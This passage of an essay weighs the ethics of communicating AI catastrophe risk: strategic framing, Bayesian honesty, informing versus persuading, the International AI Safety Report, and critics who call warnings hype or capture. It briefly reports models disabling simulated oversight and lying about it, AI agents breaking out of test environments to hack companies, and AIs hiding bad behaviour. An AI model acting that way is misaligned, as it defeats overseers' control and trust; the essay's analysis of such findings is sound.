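In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for applying this kind of strategy to AI. They believe that AI could cause human extinction but advise campaigners not to lead with that risk. They argue that politicians will defy a rich industry only if voters consider the issue a high priority, and that years of extinction warnings had not made it one. They offer three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. These findings come from other fields, and the authors acknowledge that nobody had tested them on AI warnings.

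In October 2025 they tested 18 short statements, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four and picked the most and least compelling statement in each set. Statements about jobs ranked first. Those about children also did very well and had the most consistent scores of any theme. Statements about extinction ranked last overall and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

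The survey ranked the themes but did not measure how many people each would persuade, and a message that finishes last of six can still persuade many. It also did not measure whether anyone went on to sign a petition or call a representative. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter, because they considered retraining their own responsibility. That is a problem for a theory of mobilisation that relies on jobs as its best theme. The survey also came almost a year before Coxon's thread, which at least showed that an extinction warning can get attention.

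Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about everyday harms to produce laws that also help prevent catastrophe. After a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot, for instance, legislators might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. But Trippenbach and colleagues warn that legislators might also stop at parental controls. Campaigners would have to keep connecting each harm to the need for broader rules.

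Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also chooses messages by their likely effects, but gives nearly the opposite advice. He imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI will soon be very powerful and that building it in a hurry is dangerous. The friend takes in only the first point, which is easier to grasp, and decides to help the right country build it first. Vague warnings can also backfire, because people who know only the simplest risks may relax when visible incidents stop, even if AI systems have only learned to hide their bad behaviour.

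Karnofsky therefore wants communicators to spread the harder ideas, for example that an AI could turn on the people who built it, or that reassuring test results may mislead. He wants listeners to understand these well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he generally prefers repeated conversations to viral posts. Both he and Trippenbach's group want what works, but the group measures that by whether many voters press for a law, and he measures it by whether people still understand the problem when the news looks good. His method is slower and does little for someone who will listen for only 20 seconds.

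A commenter on LessWrong argued that if a speaker can get across only one short message, and there is a real possibility that AGI is near, the best thing to say is "AGI is near." Somebody replied that "We don't know if AGI is near, but it could be" is short enough. The commenter answered that people would hear this as "we don't know" and do nothing. Another participant agreed that the longer sentence was too subtle for the general public, but saw this as a reason to be wary of mass advocacy. She would accept a simple slogan if fuller information followed and nobody used the slogan to suppress it.

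### A test that covers true statements

A person who wants to choose messages strategically needs a way to distinguish selection from deceit without having to say everything. One such rule is *Bayesian honesty*, which means not saying what the speaker expects to move the hearer's belief away from the truth. Yudkowsky first called the code in *Meta-Honesty* the "Bayesian code of honesty", because his sentences were never supposed to be evidence for something false. He dropped the name, but other forum writers kept it for this simpler rule.

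The rule applies to true statements because a listener learns from the speaker's choice of topic as well as from the words. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. For any claim H that the listener is unsure about:

odds on H after the message = odds on H before × (chance of this message if H is true ÷ chance of this message if H is false)

Both chances are the listener's own estimates of what such a speaker would say.

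The rule needs limits, because almost any true remark will push somebody's belief about something in the wrong direction. Speakers can be responsible only for errors that they can foresee and that matter to what the listener will do. They can judge the listener's belief only against the truth as they see it, so a sincere speaker who is wrong about AI can still satisfy the rule. The rule also requires less than candour, since a speaker may keep quiet about anything as long as her silence leaves nobody worse informed.

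Suppose a speaker who says "AGI is near" thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, and the listener thinks 5%. If the listener discounts slogans and moves to 40%, he is now 10 points from the speaker's view instead of 25, so the slogan passes the test. It fails if he takes it literally and moves to 90%, which is 60 points away. The commenter's defence therefore depends on how much people discount what they hear. They probably discount a trusted scientist less than an activist, so the defence is weakest for the speakers with the most influence.

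### Four practices

A campaigner may mainly fear loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer stop them. She can choose her message in at least four ways, each with its own risk of misleading people.

| Practice | What she does | What listeners may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an entry point | Opens a talk to parents with chatbots that harm teenagers, then explains loss of control | Chatbots are the whole problem |
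| Tailoring emphasis | Talks mostly about layoffs to a union and about hijacked computers to a defence committee | Her greatest worry is the one this audience shares |
| Backing an incremental policy | Supports compulsory audits, though she would prefer an international halt | Audits would make AI safe |
| Using a proxy message | Argues for a bill from the risk of bioweapons and never mentions loss of control | Bioweapons are what people like her fear most |

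Starting with chatbots is easy to defend, because parents who stay to the end will know more about AI and about Schneider. Those who leave early or see only a clip may not, though her longer writings help if the clip points to them. The plan from Trippenbach and colleagues is harder to defend. They want campaigners to connect everyday harms to audits and liability, but a campaign could do that for years without mentioning extinction, and the everyday harms would then stand in for that risk instead of introducing people to it.

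Tailoring the emphasis to the audience is usually acceptable too. Union members have good reason to hear about layoffs, and few of them will expect her to give every danger equal time. She can check herself by asking whether she would mind the union watching her speak to the defence committee. She should mind if she told one audience that AI will soon do most jobs and the other that it will barely affect the economy. Her own judgement is also at risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried about a proposal to win people over by talking about recommender systems (the software that picks what users see online), suspected that people who repeat a convenient message for long enough start to believe it.

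When she supports audits, a legislator may conclude that audits are enough. Leahy and Alfour expected praise of responsible scaling to cause the same mistake. She could prevent it by also stating the ideal policy, as Collman suggests, though the bill's opponents might then quote her. If she says nothing while she can see the legislator drawing the wrong conclusion, she fails the test.

The proxy message is more defensible than its critics usually acknowledge. The advocate who warns legislators about bioweapons, while privately fearing an AI takeover, sincerely believes that AI could help someone make a bioweapon. Legislators are voting on a bill, and her private fears don't weaken the bioweapons argument for it. Tyre found this kind of substitution common among people in AI policy and considered it ordinary political reticence, unless someone asked directly about a takeover.

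But listeners also learn from what an expert chooses to talk about. Suppose a congressional aide thinks it equally likely that the campaigner mainly fears loss of control or mainly fears bioweapons. The aide guesses that someone with the first fear would spend a whole meeting on bioweapons one time in five, and someone with the second fear four times in five. After such a meeting, the aide's probability that she mainly fears loss of control falls from 50% to 20%. The aide now has a less accurate view of what she fears, even though every sentence she spoke was true. An aide who knows that every group in Washington leads with bioweapons, whatever it fears, would not be misled, because the meeting would be equally likely under either fear.

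John's own account of how people learn makes this worse. If non-experts mostly defer to experts because they cannot check the arguments, then much of their evidence is what experts seem to fear, and a proxy message distorts that evidence.

The error can also produce the wrong law. A legislator worried about bioweapons might require companies to block dangerous biology questions and laboratories to screen orders for DNA. Neither measure would do much about an AI system that resists its operators. Once a company showed that its model refused the biology questions, the legislator could reasonably think that the main danger had passed. Soares's complaint that modest requests look "fishy" is about the speaker's credibility, but a proxy can cause this harm even when officials fully believe the speaker.

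She could say that loss of control worries her more, but that the risk of bioweapons is reason enough to pass the bill. The aide would then understand her views more accurately, and the case for the bill would be just as strong. She might lose standing with officials who find the idea of loss of control absurd, and fear of that is largely why people use the proxy.

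## The case for informing without persuading

The campaigner who admits her larger fear still wants the aide to support her bill. Some specialists in risk communication think scientists, at least, should not seek support at all. They want experts to say what they know and how sure they are, and to let people decide what to do.

### Five rules from the pandemic

Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and others published this view as five rules in the journal *Nature* in November 2020. Scientists were then contradicting each other in public about Covid-19, some calling lockdown too severe and others warning against relaxing it. The Communication Initiative's *Five Rules for Evidence Communication* summarises what they asked of communicators:

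1. *Inform, not persuade.* Be open about your aims, and resist a memorable soundbite that goes beyond the data.
2. *Offer balance, not false balance.* Give the pros and cons that matter to this audience, in a table if possible, without making a weak case look as good as a strong one.
3. *Disclose uncertainties.* Say what you don't know, and give a range where an exact number would mislead.
4. *State evidence quality.* Say whether the evidence is good or poor, and where it came from.
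5. *Inoculate against misinformation.* Find out what worries people, and warn them in advance about misleading claims they are likely to meet.

The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who advises people to think less about trust than about trustworthiness, as Spiegelhalter, Freeman and colleagues (2020) explained in *The Guardian*. A confident speaker with a good story may win trust without deserving it. To deserve it, he has to give people information that they can find, understand, use and check. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) quotes Spiegelhalter as saying that communicators constantly fail to make their information checkable. Most listeners will take information on trust, but those who know the subject should be able to check the working. "More than a 10% chance of extinction" is easy to understand, but nobody can check it until the speaker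 explains where the number came from.

Blastland and his co-authors do not forbid persuasion. In a longer version, they ask communicators to decide where their aims lie between informing and openly persuading people, and what their red lines are. The five rules are for communicators who choose to inform.

The fifth rule, on inoculating the public against false claims, fits AI badly because people disagree about which claims are false. An alarmed researcher would warn people against the claim that extinction talk is marketing, and a sceptic would warn them against the extinction talk. Each would think he was inoculating the public, and the other would call it persuasion. The rule works better for plain errors of fact, such as the headline claim that Coxon spent three years at one lab.

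### When the principles conflict

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how the experts reached their conclusions, and a statement of how uncertain those conclusions are. They hold that some of these principles matter in themselves, while others are only means to an end that scientists may trade off against one another. They want scientists to make these trade-offs on principle instead of improvising.

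Their example is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The IPCC could calculate the effects of warming water and melting glaciers reasonably well, but it could not forecast how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might start to slide into the sea. It therefore left any such acceleration out of the range and said so in a caveat. The range was precise, but it omitted what a town planning a sea wall most needed to know, and a planner who read only the numbers could easily have underestimated the risk.

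### Advocates and honest brokers

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes experts by how they try to affect their listeners' choices. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choices, often to one. An *honest broker* tries to clarify or add to them, much as a travel website shows people where they could fly without telling them where to go. Pielke also describes a *science arbiter*, who answers a decision maker's factual questions, and a *pure scientist*, who stays out of politics, though such a person may not exist.

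Suppose a senator asks what to do about AI systems that might escape human control. An advocate tells her to ban superintelligence. A broker describes a ban, compulsory testing, limits on where companies may use AI, and doing nothing, and explains the probable benefits and drawbacks of each. An arbiter waits for a question that research can answer, such as whether current models can copy themselves to another computer.

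Pielke considers advocacy essential to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the *stealth issue advocate*, who promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. The stealth advocate hides that he wants a policy at all, whereas a campaigner who uses a proxy message hides her main reason for wanting a bill. Pielke warns that people who call themselves "science communicators" and think no further about their role often become stealth advocates.

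Campaigners can sound like people who only want to inform while still pursuing their own aims. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises supporters to avoid hyperbole, admit uncertainty and listen before speaking. It also suggests treating other people's worries about jobs or bias as "natural entry points" to the supporter's own view, and telling them they can write to their representatives. The guide ends by denying that any of this takes tactics, although its six numbered pieces of advice are tactical. By Pielke's standard, it is ordinary and fairly open advocacy.

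He doubts that one person can be an honest broker in a heated dispute, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He would give the job to a committee.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI has had such a committee since November 2023, when governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a review of the science. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the committee's rules. The writers must say where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. They must disclose contributors' interests, acknowledge the limits of their evidence and make no policy recommendations.

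Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. More than 100 experts contributed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe for years, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of such warnings. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

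They aim to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not say which mistake is worse.

Bengio and colleagues' chapter on loss of control shows the method in practice. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. They report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others do not because they think AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch it in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy them.

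They then go through the evidence on each question. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it when confronted. But agents still consistently failed at longer tasks, and models could not complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. The writers conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell whether today's behaviour would grow into a real loss of control. They list "challenges for policymakers" where a campaigner would make demands. One is that keeping AI out of critical systems may sacrifice benefits, while letting it in may increase the danger if safeguards fail.

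A reader learns why experts disagree, which few campaign leaflets explain, but not how many experts are on each side. "Some" and "others" would be accurate whether the experts split evenly or nineteen to one, and a legislator might reasonably act differently in the two cases.

### A campaign sentence rewritten

Suppose a campaigner had written this in February 2026:

> Scientists agree that AI is about to escape our control and kill us all, so Congress must ban superintelligence now.

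Using the evidence in Bengio's report, someone following the five rules and acting as an honest broker might have replaced it with this:

> Experts disagree about whether AI systems could permanently escape human control. Some think this could end in human extinction, and others think that implausible. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal above all else have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Today's systems cannot work alone for long enough to escape control in the real world. They are improving quickly, though, and there is too little evidence to show how likely an escape is. Congress could limit what AI may do in places such as power grids, pay for better safety tests, or ban superintelligence. Restrictions would mean losing some of the benefits of AI, and nobody knows how much each would reduce the danger.

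The revised version drops two overclaims from the first, "agree" and "about to". Readers can now look up the experiments, and those who think extinction is far-fetched may still see a reason to pay for tests. The campaigner also won't have to retract anything if nothing terrible happens by 2030.

But the new version is six times as long and takes most of a minute to read aloud, so it would not fit into Schneider's 20-second television spot. A distracted listener may remember only that experts disagree. The new version also omits the campaigner's own opinion. She could add, "I believe the danger is great enough to justify a ban." That would make her an advocate again, but her listeners could distinguish her opinion from the evidence, and she would come much closer to satisfying Soares.

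### Who chooses the facts

An expert who recommends nothing still decides what to mention. In July 2026 a separate United Nations panel of 40 experts from 37 countries published its first report on AI, which also made no recommendations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that it concentrates on advanced AI and catastrophic risk and gives much less space to the harms of existing systems. That emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, and the panel did not explain how it had ranked its topics. They also argue that the panel played down disagreement by noting only that "no member endorses every point". They worry that a list of priorities can steer governments as effectively as a list of recommendations, though they do not doubt the members' integrity.

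According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, Pielke made a similar charge against the IPCC, the climate panel, accusing it of stealth advocacy. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* goes further and doubts that anyone can be a neutral broker, since all analysis serves some interests and values. It prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving particular interests and values but still tries to help solve the shared problem.

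Defenders of informing can concede that selecting what to report involves values, and ask experts to explain how they selected it. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its method for choosing priorities, its handling of minority views and each member's interests. Bengio and colleagues do some of this. They tell readers that the 2026 edition covers only risks emerging from the most advanced AI, and that it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had included. A reader who cares most about bias may still think this choice favours catastrophic risks, but she can see that they made it. No expert's account is free of values, as the objection holds, but presenting four options with their drawbacks is still different from making a single demand.

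### The duty to warn

People who think disaster is close may find a list of options grotesque. In *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, the Breakthrough Institute asks whether scientists who fear that inaction endangers society are morally obliged to promote the policies they think would help. In *What Is the (ethical) Role of Scientists?*, Oreskes (2014) observes that many scientists stay silent because they fear losing credibility or straying outside their field, although scientists have often spoken out effectively on broad social questions.

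Informative statements can still be alarming. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) records that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair and chair of the International AI Safety Report, said at the report's release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement warns of a danger without telling governments what to do. Blastland and his co-authors also recommend the zoologist John Krebs's checklist for emergencies, which includes telling people what precautions they can take in the meantime.

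Pielke accepts that the right role depends on the situation, and contrasts an approaching tornado with a national policy on abortion. Everyone in the tornado's path wants to live, and radar can show whether it is coming, so telling them to get to the cellar hardly takes sides. AI catastrophe resembles the tornado in that almost nobody wants it, but experts dispute whether it is coming, and the proposed protections would burden people in very different ways. Soares may be as sure as a forecaster watching the radar, but most of his audience has no comparable evidence to check. He can still call for a halt, provided he does so openly as an advocate. Bengio separates the two roles in *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with him about the February report, by marking where he stops speaking as the report's chair and starts speaking as a researcher.

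### When caution reassures

Restraint can mislead. *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, reviews studies that compared IPCC forecasts with what later happened. In 2001 the panel predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Its projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Their suggested explanation is that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one, partly because restraint is a professional norm and partly because they fear being accused of crying wolf.

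The fear has some basis. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. A spokesman then promised not to issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues ask what scientists are preserving their credibility for if they will not use it to warn people. They acknowledge that they examined only a small share of all climate forecasts, and some early ones were too high, so the evidence for the pattern is only suggestive.

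In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, from evidence published before December 2025, that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. By August, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments, as *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* describes (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Those attacks fell well short of a permanent loss of control, and the February report had noted that the length of task agents could handle was doubling about every seven months. But a reader who remembered only "lack the capabilities" would have been badly surprised by the attacks.

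Defenders of informing can reply that these failures break the rules of informing. An expert who leaves out the bad end of a range has not disclosed the uncertainty. IPCC scientists considered presenting their sea-level figures as a probable minimum, which would have alarmed the people who needed to be alarmed without recommending any action. Similarly, the rewritten campaign statement should be dated and include an estimate of how soon its fourth sentence might become false.

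That reply is sound, but Pielke's preference for committees still faces a problem. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups writing assessments lean towards undramatic conclusions more strongly than individual scientists do, because they have to agree on a text. The procedures for the first International AI Safety Report partly addressed this by allowing advisory panel members who still disagreed with the near-final draft to have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, including the view that the text was too mild.

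## The case that catastrophe warnings mislead the public

When a committee devotes a chapter to losing control of AI, it implies that this is likely enough to deserve one, even if it recommends nothing. Some critics think this alone misleads people. They argue that the warnings advertise AI products, invite rules that protect the biggest companies, draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, and belong to a funded political campaign. Critics often make several of these charges together, although each needs different evidence and some conflict.

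### Danger as advertising

When the AI industry warns that its product could kill everyone, the warning may help sales, because a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity sounds worth a very large investment. Richard Seymour makes this argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Serazio (2026) makes the same point in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

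The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that "doomers", who fear AI, and "boosters", who promote it, are "two sides of the same coin". Both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that it will be autonomous and powerful, so a listener who accepts the warning also accepts much of the sales pitch. Nine days after Coxon's thread, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quoted the passage again for worried readers in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* and called the extinction story "the narrative of Big Tech".

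None of this requires anyone to lie, and Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it. He wants critics to attack that framing instead of arguing about probabilities. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, objects to hype, regardless of its accuracy, because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry and leaves the public with little say. He thinks teaching people how AI works would not fix this, so he recommends organised opposition. By this reasoning, even an accurate warning could count as hype. Green's argument may be a good reason to oppose the industry, but it does not show that anyone misled the public.

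It is hard to establish whether the warnings help sell AI. Jacobin points out that years of extinction talk have not hurt business, but investors may have bought in because of the talk, or in spite of it after seeing what the products could do. In the short run, the alarm of September 2026 seems to have put investors off. *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in RTL Today, reported that the alarm had made stocks fall.

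### Rules that protect the biggest companies

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, calls the warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture". She argued to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies want special rules when existing laws could already hold them liable. Such rules could plausibly favour large companies, because a compulsory outside evaluation may cost a small developer about as much as a large one, and only the large one can easily afford it. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators voiced a milder suspicion that the two companies were seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety checks while no law did so.

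*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. They don't need it. Amodei's concern about losing commercial ground explains why he wants common rules, but not why Anthropic should keep racing until it gets them.

Trump asked almost the opposite question on September 14. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan 2026) reproduces the post. Trump meant the question to raise suspicion, but it weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because companies trying to capture a regulator would not ask for rules that would bankrupt them.

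Both men could be right, but about different rules. An audit requirement that the companies help to write might protect them from smaller rivals, while a ban on training more capable models would do the most harm to the companies that now train the best ones. The charge therefore has some force against Amodei, who asked for outside evaluators and limits on pace, but very little against Coxon, who suggested a temporary ban.

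### Attention to present harms

Gebru told Wired that the talk of doom is "meant to distract us". In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the British writer Jones (2026) writes that such talk masks everyday harms. He also blames journalists, who he says repeat a round number such as 10%, look aghast, and seldom ask how the catastrophe would happen or what the evidence is.

His complaint about journalists is often fair. But the claim about distraction depends on attention being roughly fixed, so that a column about extinction replaces one about surveillance or plagiarism. Some evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that attention wasn't fixed. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which the importance people gave to AI rose more in one week after Coxon's resignation than in the whole previous year. And in November, two months into the alarm, voters still cared about data centres. Bender and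 Hanna themselves write in the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), from their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that voters "widely rejected AI boosters and data center buildout".

In that episode, they accuse leading Democrats of responding to the vote by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" "grifters". This form of the charge is more plausible because a legislature can pass only a few bills on AI in a session. Whether a bill about catastrophe displaces one about present harms depends on what is in it. The audits that Trippenbach and colleagues want could help with both, but a rule that applies only to the largest training runs would do little for someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm.

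### Researchers who think AI is "normal"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, disagree with the warnings for reasons that do not depend on anyone's motives. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out their reasons. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world. They say both utopian and dystopian forecasts tend to treat AI like a separate species that may become superintelligent, a view they reject. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their position that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stressing that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

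People who accept this argument would support different laws. According to a reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, the argument is that even if superintelligence will someday threaten everyone, whatever governments do about it now will turn out to be misdirected. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Soares thought too weak. The reviewer says their argument does not apply to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

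AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can keep an AI system under control without giving it the right aims, and that governments should not prepare for risks that are still distant. The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 bear mainly on the thesis about control, since they show at least that adequate control was not yet standard practice. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the companies had secured their test environments badly and that ordinary engineering will fix this. The attacks provide much less evidence about how quickly hospitals or banks will hand decisions to AI, and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on that.

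People in this group can support much safety work. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, likewise separates AI safety from AI doom (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). If people in this group are right, warnings of extinction are mistaken, and a sincere person who issues them misinforms the public without deceiving it.

### The "hoax" and the "safety blob"

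Trump's accusation is much stronger. In one of six posts on September 14, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as the idea that AI will take over and "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Two days earlier, Amodei had warned of a network of hijacked computers, not marching robots. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put the fear in the same class as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. A hoax is a story someone spreads knowing it is false, and Trump offered no evidence that Amodei or anyone else disbelieved the warnings.

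Sacks suggests that the warnings are coordinated. He speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a "psyop" timed for the election and directed partly against open-source AI. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Coordination would not make the message false or Coxon insincere. People who strongly believe something also hire publicists and time their announcements. If Coxon had hidden such help, however, he would have been less open about who was behind him.

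Another difficulty with Sacks's position is that he leaves safety to AI developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), but treats it as a political ploy when some of them say they cannot yet ensure safety.

The most detailed version of the campaign charge is *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that opposes what it calls the censorship industry. It describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations interpret the alarming results, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. Investors in the companies also support some of the institutions that assess them. If these links are real, they are a good reason to want evaluators who are not paid by the companies or their investors. But the same loop would exist if the alarming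 results were correct, so somebody still has to check them.

Johnston, who found links between the industry and many of the loudest accounts in the backlash, says "the accusation fits the accusers just as much". That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks funding settles the matter, but it doesn't refute the accusation, since both campaigns could deserve distrust. One of the arguments he traced is that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Gebru says something close to this from the left, which is not evidence that she works for the venture capitalists who repeat it.

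### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control, so he has a reputation at stake in the argument as well. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the advertising, distraction and capture stories "clearly false" on three grounds:

1. Experts with no tie to the big companies are just as concerned as those who have one.
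2. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
3. If the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance of destruction between 10% and 50%. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

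The survey is strong evidence that the fear is common outside the companies. It is weaker evidence for what Coxon and Hubinger said, because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, and the result Alexander quotes includes no date. He also gives no comparable figure for company staff, so "just as concerned" goes a little beyond what he shows. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Bender and Ball would object to relying on AI researchers, because people who build AI, whoever employs them, have their own reasons to think it is very important.

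Alexander's evidence is better on the second point. A 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013 shows Amodei debating the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped to make AI organisations cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Those questions suggest that Brockman did not see safety talk as a sales technique. Hedley's plan also looks much like the pacing that Amodei proposed nine years later.

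Trump's question about bankruptcy is an unlikely source of support for the third ground. A company that only wanted to impress customers could advertise what its models do well without giving senators a reason to forbid the next one. This argument is stronger against the idea that the warnings are a plot to sell more AI than against the idea that a company wants rules it can meet and a rival can't, which would be a clever strategy.

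Alexander's evidence makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger. "Clearly false" is too strong for the rest, because Amodei could be completely sincere and still persuade Congress to pass a law that happens to protect Anthropic. The evidence also doesn't refute Green's and Seymour's claims about the effects of the warnings, since neither man's argument depends on anyone lying.

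### What would show that a speaker means it

Three kinds of evidence can help show whether a speaker believes a warning or gives it out of self-interest: what the speaker said before having a stake in the matter, what the speaker lost by speaking, and whether people with nothing to gain agree. By Bayes' theorem, this evidence is a better sign of sincerity than the warning itself if an insincere speaker is much less likely than a sincere one to supply it.

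Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI executive means what he says. She guesses that a sincere executive would warn the public 80% of the time. If warnings are good advertising, as the critics say, an insincere one might do so 60% of the time. Hearing a warning should then raise her confidence in his sincerity only to about 57%. Now suppose an employee, whose sincerity she also puts at 50%, gives up a fortune to speak freely. If she expects this of 10% of sincere employees and 1% of insincere ones, her confidence should rise to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the critics are right to give little weight to a chief executive's word, and why Alexander is right to look for other evidence.

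Daniel Kokotajlo is close to the second case. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon's known finances also conflict with his message. Hubinger's statement is weaker evidence because, as Seymour notes, Anthropic seems to have approved of it.

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. People who believed in the risk before they had a stake in AI may have acquired that stake because of the belief. Seymour observes that for people like Amodei, the risk was the reason to found a careful company before careless people got there. Founders who built a company on that belief may now find it hard to notice evidence against it. Sacrifices can show that people believe what they say, but not that they are right, since people have given up far more than $2 million for false beliefs. Agreement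 is weaker evidence when everyone has read the same books and attended the same conferences.

Critics should face the same test. Gebru's job at Google ended in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and she still holds the views that contributed to that loss. Bender and colleagues open their reading list with Bender and Hanna's own book and ask people to pre-order Gebru's, much as Soares asked people to pre-order his. If LeCun was unworried before he had an AI company to protect, he is as sincere as Amodei, who is alarmed, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the danger.

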